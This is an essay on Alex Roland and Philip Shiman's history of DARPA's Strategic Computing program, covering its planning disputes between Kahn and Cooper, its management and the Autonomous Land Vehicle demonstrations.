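# Alex Roland on how DARPA managed Strategic Computing, 1983–1993

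## The book, the agency and the program

Strategic Computing (SC) was an American research program to build machines that could see, understand speech and reason. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US Department of Defense, ran it from 1983 to 1993. It cost about $1 billion on top of what the agency already spent on computers. The money went into chips, computer architecture (how a machine's processors and memory fit together) and artificial intelligence software. DARPA meant to advance all of these at once and combine the results in working military systems. The program never produced the intelligent machine DARPA wanted, but it did produce some notable hardware and software. Around 1990, High Performance Computing, a supercomputing effort run across several federal agencies, absorbed what was left.

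In *Strategic Computing*, the main history of the program, Roland and Shiman (2002) ask why DARPA created SC, how it worked and what it achieved. The first question is part of an old argument about what drives technology. Veterans of SC tended to say that the research was ready and had to be acted on. A historian can point instead to the politics of the early 1980s, when the Reagan defense buildup coincided with alarm over Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national plan for intelligent computers. Asking how SC worked also means asking whether DARPA manages research better than other agencies, as its admirers claim, and whether anyone can direct a whole field from one office near Washington. Roland and Shiman were cautious about what SC achieved because they thought in 2002 that it was, in many ways, too soon to tell.

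### How the book came about

Alex Roland is a historian of war and technology and a professor emeritus at Duke University. According to Duke's *Alex Roland, Professor Emeritus*, he worked as a historian at NASA from 1973 to 1981 and came to believe that the agency lost its way after the Apollo moon landings. This has some bearing on SC because Roland was already a critic of NASA when the book used "NASA style" as shorthand for managing toward a fixed goal on a fixed schedule.

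Philip Shiman, Roland's research associate, did most of the research and conducted most of the interviews. He also drafted four of the ten chapters: those on computer architecture (chapter 5), the self-driving vehicle (chapter 7), the program's middle years (chapter 8) and its disappearance (chapter 9). The findings in those chapters are the work of both men, though the overall verdict is Roland's.

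DARPA commissioned the work. An intermediary approached Roland in March 1992, and that November he and Shiman met Stephen Squires, who had helped to run SC and by then headed a DARPA computing office. Squires wanted a history based mainly on interviews with himself and his colleagues, telling the story as they saw it, but the historians wanted other evidence to check that story against. Roland later thought that each side had left the meeting believing the other had given way. The contract took eight months to negotiate, largely because Duke would promise only the historians' "best effort" to understand the program, while DARPA's agents insisted on a manuscript that DARPA found acceptable. The final contract used Duke's wording. The second contract, signed in February 1995, kept that wording but also required the buyer's approval for any publication.

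Then a new office director, Howard Frank, decided to cancel the history. Roland and Shiman report that he thought a favorable history would look like a whitewash and an unfavorable one would give the agency's enemies a weapon. Frank relented, then changed his mind again and withdrew the money. Roland ended the project before its planned completion date, and he and Duke covered the shortfall.

So the book is not an official history, and a sponsor is unlikely to have ordered its conclusion that SC missed its main aim. The authors' limited access to records is a more serious worry. DARPA never refused them a file outright, but it never gave them the full access it had promised. Many of the computing office's records were thrown away when the agency moved buildings in the early 1990s. Better papers turned up in the garages and attics of former employees. Most people laughed when asked for their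 e-mail, but one program manager, Ronald Ohlander, handed over all of his from his DARPA years.

The surviving documents are also unreliable in places. At one meeting, veterans of the program dismissed a document the historians had relied on, saying its writers had cooked it for Congress. The historians asked whether any SC document was simply truthful, and nobody could name one. Roland and Shiman therefore looked for agreement among participants, checked testimony and documents against each other, and sent the draft to people who had been there. They also used their own experience as DARPA contractors to judge what was plausible, which is a weaker test, given how badly that contract went. The preface describes Squires as having both "remarkable intelligence" and "petulant imperiousness."

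The authors held about seventy interviews of their own. They interviewed Robert Kahn, the computing-office director who conceived SC, four times, but Robert Cooper, the DARPA director who sold it to Congress, only once. That imbalance matters wherever the two men's accounts differ. Roland also says he became good friends with Clinton Kelly, who managed SC's military applications. Most interviewees would not criticize one another on the record, although informally they held strong views.

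The book is most dependable on the successive written plans, the sequence of events and who held which post. It is less dependable on private motives. It is also less dependable on exact sums for single projects, because DARPA often moved money between projects without recording it fully in the files the authors saw. *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the authors follow individuals more than institutions or policies and do not treat the technologies in much depth. The first three chapters are named for three DARPA managers. Such a book is likely to find causes in personalities, and readers may want to ask each time whether a different manager would have met the same obstacle.

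### Connection as the test

Roland judges the program by what he calls connection. He draws here on the historian Thomas Hughes, whose *Networks of Power* treats electrification as the work of "system builders" who had to assemble people and equipment and even create customers for electricity. In *A SHOT Dilemma*, a talk to fellow historians of technology, Roland (2025) calls Hughes his mentor.

SC needed connections among people, among components and with users. DARPA's managers, the university researchers and the companies had to share some idea of what they were building, or results would stay in the laboratory. New chips had to work in the new computers, which had to run the artificial intelligence software. The armed services or commercial buyers then had to take up the finished product, a handover DARPA called "transition."

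Roland and Shiman defend the test on the ground that SC, unlike most research programs, set this goal for itself at the outset. That seems fair. But they also grant that the term is powerful partly because it is flexible, and that flexibility can mislead. If a vision program never works well enough to steer a vehicle, one can accurately call that a failure to connect software with vehicle, but the cause may be that nobody yet knew how to write the software. Better coordination would fix a failure to connect, but it would do little or nothing about software that nobody knows how to write.

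### How DARPA worked

President Eisenhower created the agency in 1958, after the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit. It was called ARPA until 1972, when "Defense" was added to its name. Its early task was to discourage the armed services from pursuing duplicate and far-fetched projects, but within a few years it was promoting new technology itself. It would take an idea far enough to prove it could work, then look for someone else to develop it.

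DARPA had very few people for the money it managed. In 1981 it had a budget of $576.2 million and a staff of 147 (a later note in the book counts 141). About half were program managers, the officials who choose, fund and oversee research projects in one field. Roland and Shiman calculate that this came to $7.68 million per program manager, roughly 150 times the budget per head in the Defense Department as a whole. Agents elsewhere in the department or in private firms handled the contracting. A program manager could sometimes approve a proposal within days, where other agencies might take months or years. Most of the program managers in computing came from the research community they funded and returned to it after a few years. They expected most of the projects they funded to fail.

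The Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), which ran DARPA's computing research from 1962 to 1986, worked in an even more personal way. It chose eight university "centers of excellence," and most of its money in the 1960s and 1970s went to a few institutions, chiefly MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. The argument for this was that it brought together a critical mass of good researchers, expensive machines and graduate students, but critics objected that a few schools with similar views would set the national agenda and leave everyone else short of money.

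Conflicts of interest were also an obvious danger. IPTO's first director, J. C. R. Licklider, helped a former MIT colleague develop the proposal for a large computing project at MIT, apparently reviewed the proposal by himself, and later returned to MIT to direct the project. Yet Roland and Shiman found few complaints of favoritism, even from researchers outside the circle, who mostly thought the results were worth the money.

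### Licklider's trust and Heilmeier's questions

Licklider was a psychologist who believed that people and computers would come to think in partnership. He ran IPTO from 1962 to 1964 and again in 1974–75. He found able people who shared the broad aim, gave them long and generous support, and left the details to them. Allen Newell, an artificial intelligence pioneer at Carnegie Mellon, recalled of the ARPA grants of the 1960s, "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with." Time-sharing (many users working on one computer at once), computer graphics and networking all advanced under this approach. Artificial intelligence was slower to produce results, but IPTO kept funding it.

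By the 1970s Washington had less patience. In 1970 Congress passed the Mansfield amendment, which barred the Defense Department from basic research, and although Congress repealed it the following year, the department kept the habits it had adopted to comply. George Heilmeier, an electrical engineer who became DARPA's director in 1975, brought this temper into the agency. He expected every proposal to answer six questions:

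1. What are the limits of current practice?
2. Where does the technology stand today?
3. What is new about the idea?
4. How would one measure success?
5. What are the milestones and the "mid-term" exams?
6. How will the director know that the work is making progress?

Roland and Shiman concede that none of these questions is unreasonable, and a basic researcher could answer most of them. The harm came from how strictly Heilmeier applied them and from his insistence on a practical military use. He recalled a delegation from the artificial intelligence community telling him that his job was to get money to good people and ask no questions, which he called irresponsible. He sharply cut research on speech understanding when it missed its benchmarks, and backed a simulated Navy command center that could model war games for the Pacific Fleet. Computer networking did well under him because its managers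 could show results that the armed forces were already using.

Basic research fell from about 60 percent of IPTO's money in the early 1970s to 42 percent in the budget for fiscal 1980. Heilmeier was responsible for only part of that drop. IPTO had funded only basic research in the 1960s but had begun to add applied work before he arrived, and he left in 1977. He sped up the shift while holding IPTO's total budget flat.

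Kahn took over IPTO in 1979 on condition that its budget would grow, and he wanted much of the new money to go to basic research. Cooper became director of DARPA in 1981. Roland and Shiman's chronology shows how often the posts above and around SC changed hands after that.

| Post | Dates | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| Director of DARPA | July 1981–July 1985 | Robert Cooper |
| | July 1985–January 1986 | James Tegnalia (acting) |
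| | January 1986–February 1988 | Robert Duncan |
| | February 1988–July 1989 | Raymond Colladay |
| | July 1989–April 1990 | Craig Fields |
| | April 1990–June 1991 | Victor Reis |
| | June 1991–1995 | Gary Denman |
| Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) | August 1979–September 1985 | Robert Kahn |
| | September 1985–June 1986 | Saul Amarel |
| Engineering Applications Office (EAO) | November 1984–June 1986 | Clinton Kelly |
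| Information Science and Technology Office (ISTO) | June 1986–November 1987 | Saul Amarel |
| | November 1987–September 1989 | Jack Schwartz |
| | September–November 1989 | Stephen Squires (acting) |
| | November 1989–June 1991 | Barry Boehm |
| Computer Systems Technology Office (CSTO) | June 1991–September 1993 | Stephen Squires |
| | September 1993–1995 | John Toole |
| Software and Intelligent Systems Technology Office (SISTO) | June 1991–August 1992 | Barry Boehm |
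| | August–December 1992 | Duane Adams |
| | February 1993–1995 | Edward Thompson |

The preface has Squires directing ISTO in November 1992. By this chronology ISTO had been gone for seventeen months and he was running CSTO.

### Push and pull

Licklider and Heilmeier disagreed about how much to ask of researchers. A related choice is whether to start a program with research or with an application. Under technology push, a manager funds promising research and expects useful applications to follow. Under demand pull, which the book also calls technology pull, the manager chooses the application first and bases the research agenda on its requirements.

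DARPA's work on networks involved both push and pull. IPTO built the ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet, because its managers saw that linking computers would make them much more useful. This was push, since no military service had asked for the network and the services became interested only once it worked. But the ARPANET ran over wires, which cannot reach a ship at sea or an army headquarters on the move. The military's need to connect them helped set the next research problem, which was how to send the same kind of data by radio, and this was pull. The ARPANET also shows why researchers distrust forecasts of use, since its planners expected people to share distant computers, but e-mail drove its growth.

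With push, the manager has to judge people and fields, and the risk is years of good papers that nobody outside the laboratory uses. A manager using pull has to judge what the application will need and by when, and the schedule may come to depend on an invention that no one has made. DARPA had faced both risks before 1983. It faced them together in SC because Kahn wanted to build the program mainly on push and Cooper, his superior, mainly on pull.

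## Planning the program by technology push or demand pull

Kahn and Cooper both thought SC was worth doing and would eventually give the armed forces better machines, but they disagreed about how much anyone could promise in advance. They had to settle this in a written plan, because Congress was unlikely to vote hundreds of millions of dollars without one and the researchers needed one they could follow.

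### What each man wanted

Kahn had helped design the ARPANET and, with Vinton Cerf, devised the rules by which separate networks exchange data over the Internet. He wanted to fund the "technology base," meaning general research on chips, computer architecture and artificial intelligence. He was sure that military uses would follow, but he would not say exactly what they would be or when they would arrive. He argued that demanding this was like asking Lewis and Clark to describe in advance what they would find. They adjusted their route as they learned the country, and Kahn wanted to be able to adjust the program in the same way.

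The comparison is imperfect because Lewis and Clark knew they were heading for the Pacific and could tell whether they were getting closer, while nobody could measure how far off machine intelligence was. If only some lines of research lead to the goal, a manager needs a way to recognize the bad ones before the money runs out. Roland and Shiman raise this problem and find no general rule for it in Kahn's position. In practice, IPTO relied on program managers who knew their fields well enough to notice when a project had stalled. That can work while good managers stay. But they learned much of what they knew from the people they funded, and Allen Newell said of the office, "The guys who ran IPTO were ourselves." Kahn was now asking Congress to trust this arrangement with more money than IPTO had spent in its first two decades.

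Cooper was an electrical engineer who had run NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. In January 1977 he took a week to approve a new parallel computer there for processing spacecraft images, but NASA did not receive it until May 1983. He came to DARPA determined to move research from universities into industry faster. He also asked, as any funder might, why the program needed $700 million rather than $600 million, and how anyone would know halfway through whether the work was on course. Heilmeier had asked similar questions in the 1970s. Cooper's answer was to choose machines that a commander in the field would want, set a date for each, and work back to the research they required.

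Kahn and his colleagues thought that Cooper had brought this method from NASA, where it had served the Apollo moon program well. But Apollo's engineers were mostly applying things they already knew how to do, whereas a July 1983 version of the SC plan admitted that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs," which nobody can schedule. If the manager of an application designed his system around components that researchers had yet to invent, he might wait for them indefinitely. If he used what he could already buy, he might finish on time, but his project would no longer pull any research forward. The plan did not resolve this problem. Still, pull had an advantage over Kahn's approach because outsiders can see when a program misses a date.

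Kahn disputed parts of this account when he read it in draft. He told the historians that he and Cooper had less a dispute than "a failure to come to a meeting of the minds." He also objected to their phrase "act of faith" for the kind of investment he was asking Congress to make.

### Three drafts

Kahn proposed the program to Cooper in the fall of 1981, and the two toured the country to gauge interest. Researchers were enthusiastic, but companies were not. Cooper concluded that industry had "no vision," though American chip and computer firms were then setting up joint research ventures. The companies may have been wary of working with the government or of breaking antitrust laws. Cooper then asked Kahn for a written proposal, which went through three main versions.

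| | September 1982 | May 1983 | October 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Six years | Ten years, in two phases | Ten years |
| Cost | $648–730 million | $689 million for the first phase | About $600 million for the first phase |
| Military applications | One or two, the rest to follow later | Pilot's assistant, battle management, underwater vehicle | Pilot's Associate, battle management, land vehicle |
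| Foreign rival | Japan | Soviet Union | Japan, echoed in the title's "New-Generation" |

In September 1982 Kahn asked for money for three fields he judged ripe: microelectronics, supercomputers and artificial intelligence. He did not yet present them as parts of one machine. He called the artificial intelligence work "generic applications," meaning software that did tasks such as understanding speech or interpreting images and that many different users could adapt. Roland and Shiman suspect that he was using Cooper's word, "applications," for research he wanted to do anyway. That seems right, since he left most of the specific military systems to a later program.

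Cooper showed the idea privately to influential members of Congress and their aides. They liked it but told him to come back with something harder-hitting. Kahn's May 1983 draft, "Strategic Computing and Survivability," gave Cooper much of what he needed, with numerical targets for nearly everything. Signal-processing computers, then capable of 10 to 50 million operations a second, were to reach a trillion by 1990. Speech systems were to handle 10,000 words in an office and 500 in a place as noisy as a cockpit. Yet the draft allotted applications only $130.5 million of the first-phase money.

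Kahn also pointed out a difficulty that one could miss by looking only at these targets. He expected most of the gain in speed to come from parallel computers, which split a job among many processors. Numerical calculations suit them because one can divide the work in advance. The symbolic reasoning used in artificial intelligence is harder to divide, and the machine has to split up the work while it is running. So a parallel computer could be a thousand times faster at arithmetic but gain far less speed at reasoning. Roland and Shiman remark that the passage could serve as a post mortem on this part of SC.

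Cooper still did not think he could sell the plan. In September 1983, while Kahn was in the hospital for surgery, Cooper gave it to Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had arrived from Xerox's Palo Alto research center the month before. She was known for turning Carver Mead's ideas about chip design into simple rules that students could use. Conway took her instructions as a "clear and reset," and her team rewrote the plan in a contractor's offices some miles from DARPA. Kahn remembered his deputy, Duane Adams, telling him that Cooper first wanted the draft "punchier" and then wanted it redone from scratch. Kahn found the result "inflammatory." When Cooper asked him to supply the missing time lines, he agreed on condition that nobody's name appeared on the report.

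DARPA issued the plan on 28 October 1983 as *Strategic Computing: New-Generation Computing Technology*. The executive summary opened with Cooper's argument, citing "certain critical problems in defense," and then turned to Kahn's, citing the opportunity offered by "recent advances." The body of the plan gave more weight to Cooper's argument. The applications now set the requirements for the intelligent software, the software set those for the computers, and the computers set those for the chips. For example, the Navy's battle management system would need an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human specialists) with about 20,000 rules, running at 10 billion instructions a second. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules, and ordinary computers ran at 30 to 40 million instructions a second.

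Conway's team also cut the artificial intelligence work to four subjects and tied each to an application. Speech research would address the needs of the Pilot's Associate, vision research those of the Autonomous Land Vehicle, and natural language research those of battle management. The fourth subject, expert systems, had to serve all three applications.

It is less clear that the applications determined the dates. Kahn got the time lines by asking specialists, most of them from the circle DARPA already funded, where their fields might be in five or ten years with enough money. So the deadlines supposed to pull the research along came largely from the researchers' own forecasts.

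### The pyramid and the time line

Kahn's May draft had two diagrams on facing pages, and both stayed in the October plan. One, which became known as the SC pyramid, shows the program as a stack of layers, with progress in each making the next possible. By October the bottom layer was infrastructure, such as networks and shared equipment. Above it were microelectronics, computer architecture, artificial intelligence and the military applications, with machine intelligence at the top. Computer scientists could recognize their own program in the pyramid. The other diagram, the time line, is a chart of dated milestones that Congress could read as a schedule. Arrows link each research result to the application that needs it. Charles Buffalano, later Cooper's deputy, drew up the time line with Kahn and another DARPA official, Craig Fields.

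Roland and Shiman call the two diagrams incompatible. In the pyramid, the research determines which applications are possible, while on the time line the application and its date are fixed and the research has to fit them. They argue that people who disagreed about this could not run a coherent program.

Roland and Shiman explain the risk with two further ideas, path dependence and the "point solution." Path dependence is the economists' term for cases in which the steps taken along the way help to determine where one ends up. Kahn believed that only some lines of research would ever reach machine intelligence and that nobody could tell in advance which, so he wanted to start several at once. A point solution is a single technology made to serve one objective. The October plan required researchers to produce the kind of computer vision that one particular vehicle needed, by a particular year,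 so general progress in vision was not enough. Working toward such a target takes effort away from the field as a whole, and a project can stall trying to stay exactly on course. The opposite danger is to follow whatever comes easily and never get near machine intelligence. Roland and Shiman think that Kahn knew how to avoid both dangers but could not turn his judgment into a plan that someone else could use.

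Calling technology push and demand pull "incompatible" may be too strong. DARPA had combined them in its work on networks, and Roland and Shiman say elsewhere that they are "not entirely incompatible." The conflict becomes serious when a research result is late, because a manager must then either change the application or spend more to get the result. Conway's team could have written a rule for that case and a procedure for passing results from one layer to the next, but it wrote neither. The plan's chapter on management dealt mainly with panels, working groups, budgets and progress reviews.

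### Selling the plan

The computer scientists were the easiest to persuade, because the money was new and did not come out of anyone's existing grant. Kahn, Cooper and Conway told them first about the technology base, then about Japan, and last about the products for the military. Many doubted that DARPA could deliver what it was promising, but they regarded that as DARPA's problem. They worried more that the favored universities would get everything, and Cooper promised open competition for the contracts.

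A smaller group objected to the purpose of Strategic Computing (SC). Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, formed by computer scientists worried about nuclear war, saw the program's applications as a step toward "killer robots." Many people also suspected that SC was a front for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defense program that President Reagan had announced in March 1983. Cooper says he named both programs, and the similar names probably added to the suspicion. But he did not expect missile defense to work in his lifetime, and Roland and Shiman found no evidence of a hidden link between the programs.

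At the Pentagon, the applications came first. An admiral had no particular reason to support better chip design, but he might well support a system that helped a fleet commander deal with several targets at once. Each service had an application, as the review in Issues in Science and Technology points out: the Pilot's Associate for the Air Force, battle management for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Cooper also meant the applications to steer IPTO's research money in a direction he could explain to politicians.

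Congress wanted a visible return too. The plan it received, quoted in Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s*, raised the prospect of "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" capable of reconnaissance and attack missions. But the best argument in Congress was competition from Japan. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems whom IPTO had long funded, had just published a book with Pamela McCorduck warning that the Japanese were about to dominate artificial intelligence. Anthony Battista, a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper in April 1983 that DARPA seemed indifferent to the threat. He recommended spending substantially more than the $50 million Cooper had requested for the first year.

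Cooper was not very worried about the Fifth Generation. He thought the Japanese mainly wanted machine translation, and he and Kahn came back from Japan convinced that Japanese researchers were behind and on the wrong technical path. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he told the historians, and said he had gone to Japan specifically to gather material for the argument. Kahn's attitude is less clear. His September 1982 draft used Japanese competition as its main justification, so either he took it more seriously at that stage or he was already writing for Congress.

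Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December 1983. By then some backers saw SC as a research fund, others as a weapons program and others as an answer to Japan, so they were bound to judge it by different standards. One participant at a 1985 conference said "We've got the money" to explain why SC was already a success.

In their conclusion, Roland and Shiman trace SC to four factors that came together in the early 1980s: the belief among DARPA's computer scientists that their technologies were ripe, Reagan's military spending, Japan's Fifth Generation program, and the partnership of Kahn and Cooper. They decline to guess whether SC would have happened without any one of these, but Paul Losleben, a DARPA program manager, said it would never have happened without the Fifth Generation. Only the first factor is about the state of the technology, and Congress's decision to fund SC is poor evidence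 that the technology was ready.

### Doubts and omissions

Richard DeLauer, Cooper's superior at the Pentagon, set up the Defense Science Board's *Task Force on Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* in January 1983. Its members broadly endorsed DARPA's choice of applications, but Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett dissented. Brooks had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, and Everett had helped build the computers for the SAGE air defense network. Both doubted that artificial intelligence was as far along as the plan implied. Everett thought the services needed a better understanding of their own problems more than they needed computer power. Brooks feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that nobody was ready to solve.

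Roland and Shiman conclude from this that Kahn was pushing a technology and Cooper was inventing uses for it, and that neither listened carefully to what the services wanted. The criticism is strongest against Cooper, because demand pull is supposed to start with a customer's need, and DARPA had largely supplied the demand itself. The criticism also came too late to matter, since the task force did not report until December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the money.

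Brooks recommended that the Pentagon promote powerful microcomputers, which the commercial market was already improving and whose importance Kahn had missed. Apple had introduced the Apple II in 1977 and IBM its personal computer in 1981, but most computer scientists in DARPA's circle looked down on such machines. Commercial spending on them would eventually far exceed SC's billion dollars and take computing in directions that Kahn and most other specialists had not foreseen. The planners nevertheless set out to map the whole field of computing for ten years ahead, and the quality of that map depended on how much they knew about developments outside their own circle.

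The Internet was missing for a different reason. Networks were in the plan as part of the infrastructure, but Barry Leiner, who managed DARPA's network research, politely declined Kahn's invitation to the first planning meeting and stayed out of SC. He already had enough money for his work, and he feared that a billion-dollar program would attract scrutiny and opposition. Failed projects also drew less notice on a small budget. Leiner lost little by staying out, because the computers that SC bought for researchers increased the demand for networks anyway. So one of DARPA's most important projects went ahead without the time line or a military application to pull it. That counts in favor of push, though Leiner was building on the ARPANET, which had already shown that the basic idea worked.

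### Was the technology ripe?

Others shared Kahn's optimism. Nilsson (2013), in *DARPA's Strategic Computing Program*, writes that expert systems and other artificial intelligence techniques showed great promise in the early 1980s, while computer hardware was improving rapidly. Many researchers believed that artificial intelligence had fallen short of its early predictions only because computers were too weak. If they were right, a program to build much faster computers would solve much of the problem.

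In *ARPA and SCI*, a long review of the book, Gwern Branwen argues that this was the basic mistake and that the managers' quarrels had little to do with what went wrong. The faster computers did arrive, but expert systems could not make good use of them, because adding more rules did not produce anything like general intelligence and nobody found a practical way to write down all that a human expert knows. A shortage of computing power held back computer vision, but the shortage was too large for SC to make up. Branwen thinks that an agency of DARPA's size can seldom make a technology work before its time, and that it does better to watch for techniques that are maturing and help them along. He notes that Roland and Shiman begin by favoring explanations based on people and politics but come close to this view by the end.

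Some figures in the book support him. Roland and Shiman quote an estimate that the human brain performs 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second, against about 2 × 10⁷ for a computer of the late 1970s. In May 1983 Kahn was aiming for machines a thousand to ten thousand times faster than existing ones. Even if he had succeeded completely, they would still have been millions of times slower than the brain. Such estimates are very rough, and a useful military system does not have to match a whole brain, but the gap is so large that better management could hardly have closed it in ten years.

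Brooks and Everett questioned whether the technology was ripe when the program was just getting started, which is much harder than explaining a failure afterward by saying that its time had not come. If they and Branwen are right, both Kahn and Cooper were wrong about artificial intelligence, since the pyramid depended on it as much as the time line did. Kahn's approach would have made the mistake less costly because it would have left DARPA free to move the money when a field stalled, whereas Cooper's applications had committed the agency to delivering particular machines by particular dates.

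## Coordinating research and applications on a schedule

Under the October 1983 plan, a program manager in IPTO was to run SC, and a review group from the armed services, industry and the universities was to meet every quarter. DARPA's planners warned that their time line was "not a closed system 'PERT' chart," which lists every task in a project and shows which must finish before the next can start. The planners had left gaps for technologies they would choose later, so whoever ran SC would have to make many of the connections during the work, but Kahn, Cooper and Conway could not agree on who was running it.

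### Who was in charge

Kahn expected to run SC the way he ran everything else in IPTO. He kept the whole program in his head and gave each program manager a piece of it. Cooper recalled that Kahn had the tasks worked out "down at the minute level in his brain" and never wrote them down. One colleague compared working for him to being handed a brush and a fence on which Kahn had painted a single board. For computer architecture, Kahn drew a grid with three kinds of machine along one side and three levels of funding along the other. His managers could see that he wanted projects of different kinds and sizes, but not how many of each or why. This approach suited his view of research as exploration, but nobody else could take over a program run this way.

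Conway cared more about procedure. She wanted to settle who would set the goals, who would check that the parts fitted together, and how a university's results would reach a company. SC needed these answers, but she never had clear authority to supply them. Her title, Assistant Director for Strategic Computing, could mean that she assisted either Kahn or Cooper. She apparently took it to mean Cooper, who did not correct her. Kahn remembered Cooper calling the arrangement "creative tension," and Roland and Shiman think Cooper was using Conway to keep Kahn from taking over the program. Kahn and Conway competed for control through the first half of 1984, and SC had no single leader.

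In July 1984 Cooper moved SC out of IPTO and into his own office. Kahn remained head of IPTO and took charge of SC's technical development. Conway became DARPA's chief scientist and kept her SC title, but her role was now clearly that of Cooper's assistant. Cooper put Charles Buffalano, who had worked for him at NASA, between Kahn and Conway as director of applications. Buffalano was supposed to keep the peace, but he also liked to teach DARPA how NASA managed large projects. He once took Kahn to NASA's Goddard center to learn its methods, but after hearing how DARPA worked, Goddard's chief scientist said that DARPA had the better system. Kahn's supporters enjoyed repeating this story and may have embellished it.

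In November 1984 Cooper reorganized again, creating the Engineering Applications Office (EAO) under Clinton Kelly and moving Conway into it. The new office gave the applications managers a base for dealing with the armed services, and it separated Conway from Kahn. Cooper may also have doubted that Kahn would give applications their share of money and attention. The people building military systems now worked in a different office from most of the people doing the research those systems needed.

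SC had twelve programs by then, seven with managers in IPTO and five with managers elsewhere. The managers could still talk to each other at monthly meetings, where they presented their plans to Cooper, Kahn, Conway and Buffalano. Everyone there could learn that a project was late, but the program managers who depended on it had no power to do anything about it.

### Critical path technologies

DARPA used the term "critical path technologies" for research that had to finish on time because an application depended on it. One was the Butterfly, a parallel computer that Bolt, Beranek & Newman (BBN) was already developing with DARPA's money. SC's planners recommended it for battle-management simulations, although DARPA did not expect to evaluate the machine until the spring of 1986. The manager of the simulations therefore had to choose between waiting for the new machine and buying an existing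 one, a choice built into the 1983 plan. Buying made sense for each manager, but if they all did it, the applications would create no demand for the new technology.

Someone above both projects could have settled such a case, but Roland and Shiman found that nobody at DARPA had this job. The Good Science Project adds that managers in the technology base did not report to the applications managers and could set their own priorities. Cooper had the authority to overrule them, but he, Kahn and Conway had all gone by the fall of 1985, and none of them left a procedure for others to use.

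DARPA did not control all the research it was trying to schedule. The planners had counted on chips made of gallium arsenide, which can be faster than silicon and withstands radiation better. DARPA lost that work when Cooper transferred its missile-defense research to the Strategic Defense Initiative. John Alic, reviewing the book in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that the Pentagon had already given another program a near-monopoly on silicon chip research, a fact the book misses. DARPA therefore had less control over the lower layers of its pyramid than the diagram implied.

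New contracting rules in 1984 also made informal coordination harder by requiring program managers to advertise for proposals and limit their contact with researchers who might bid. Paul Losleben, who managed SC's chip-making services, said he was "accomplishing less" with twice his old budget.

### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) depended more on new research than the other applications did. It was supposed to plan a route across country, monitor the ground with sensors and avoid obstacles at up to 60 kilometers an hour. DARPA's planners estimated the computing this would take by scaling up from laboratory experiments. The multiples below are calculated from the figures in their 1983 plan.

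| | Needed for the ALV | Available in 1983 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the expert system | 6,500 | About 2,000 | About 3 |
| Rules applied per second | 7,000 | 50–100 | 70–140 |
| Instructions per second for vision | 10–100 billion | 30–40 million | About 250–3,300 |

The ALV needed an expert system with three times as many rules as existing ones and a far greater increase in speed. The Good Science Project mistakenly applies the multiple for rules to speed, writing that the system had to be up to three times faster. The computers also had to fit into 6 to 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt.

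Picking out a road in a video image would take new software as well as faster computers. Kelly and Ronald Ohlander, who managed artificial intelligence research in IPTO, asked vision researchers what they could achieve and by when. Kelly thought their answers too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent to them." The researchers objected and he partly relented, but they still considered the schedule too hard, and Ohlander called it "a real stretch."

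Three sets of managers had to make the vehicle work. Kelly and William Isler ran the ALV from EAO. At IPTO, Ohlander ran the vision research and Stephen Squires ran the work on parallel computers. In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a 42-month, $10.6 million contract to build the vehicle and install what the researchers produced. The University of Maryland supplied the first vision software.

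The contracts for the wider vision research came later, although the vehicle was supposed to depend on its results. Eight teams received contracts between January and August 1985, and three more in 1986. DARPA had also added an extra demonstration in May 1985, perhaps to have something to show during Congress's budget hearings. With so little time, Martin built the vehicle mostly from off-the-shelf parts.

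At that demonstration the ALV followed a road for 1,016 meters in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace. The rules let it steer without its vision system for up to a quarter of the distance, but it did so for less than that. In November 1985 it had to take a sharp curve, reach 10 kilometers an hour on some straight stretches and turn around at a junction, this time using vision throughout. It passed, and did well again in June 1986. In summer 1987, with software from Hughes, it drove across open country on a route it had chosen from a digital map, which Roland and Shiman describe as a first for an autonomous vehicle. At the November 1987 demonstration it reached 20 kilometers an hour and averaged 14, four more than DARPA required. It also steered around plastic trash cans at up to 8 kilometers an hour.

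Martin kept meeting its targets, but much of the software was useful for little else. The vision system behaved differently from day to day as the light changed. Shadows, dirt tracked onto the pavement, and low autumn sun glinting off pebbles in the road all interfered with it. One Maryland program worked only on flat roads. Another could handle hills but not curves, and a third could handle both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. A subcontractor's program for avoiding obstacles worked on roads but not in a parking lot. With the next demonstration never more than months away, Martin's engineers concentrated on what would work on their test track.

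DARPA had also meant university researchers to test experimental software on the ALV. Martin's engineers, who ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration, had little time to work with them. The vehicle's computers did not run Unix, the operating system most academics used, and Martin had no connection to the ARPANET, which DARPA had built, until at least late 1987. Researchers who wanted to use the ALV had to travel to Denver and adapt their programs there.

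Ohlander tried two remedies. In 1985 he backed a proposal from Carnegie Mellon University to build two test vehicles of its own from commercial vans for less than $1.2 million. Budget cuts reduced the number to one, which the university called Navlab. He also drafted a plan under which one contractor or team in each branch of artificial intelligence would combine everyone's results into a working system. That group could test the system without a public deadline and hand a new version to the application about every two years.

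This came closest to making someone responsible for coordination. But Ohlander had left DARPA by the time he finished the draft, the agency never formally adopted it, and Saul Amarel, Kahn's successor at IPTO, had little faith in the approach. Carnegie Mellon, which took on the task for vision, also ran into a problem that formal adoption would not have solved. Other teams' programs were hard to combine and rarely worked well outside the laboratory, so Carnegie Mellon wrote most of what it needed itself.

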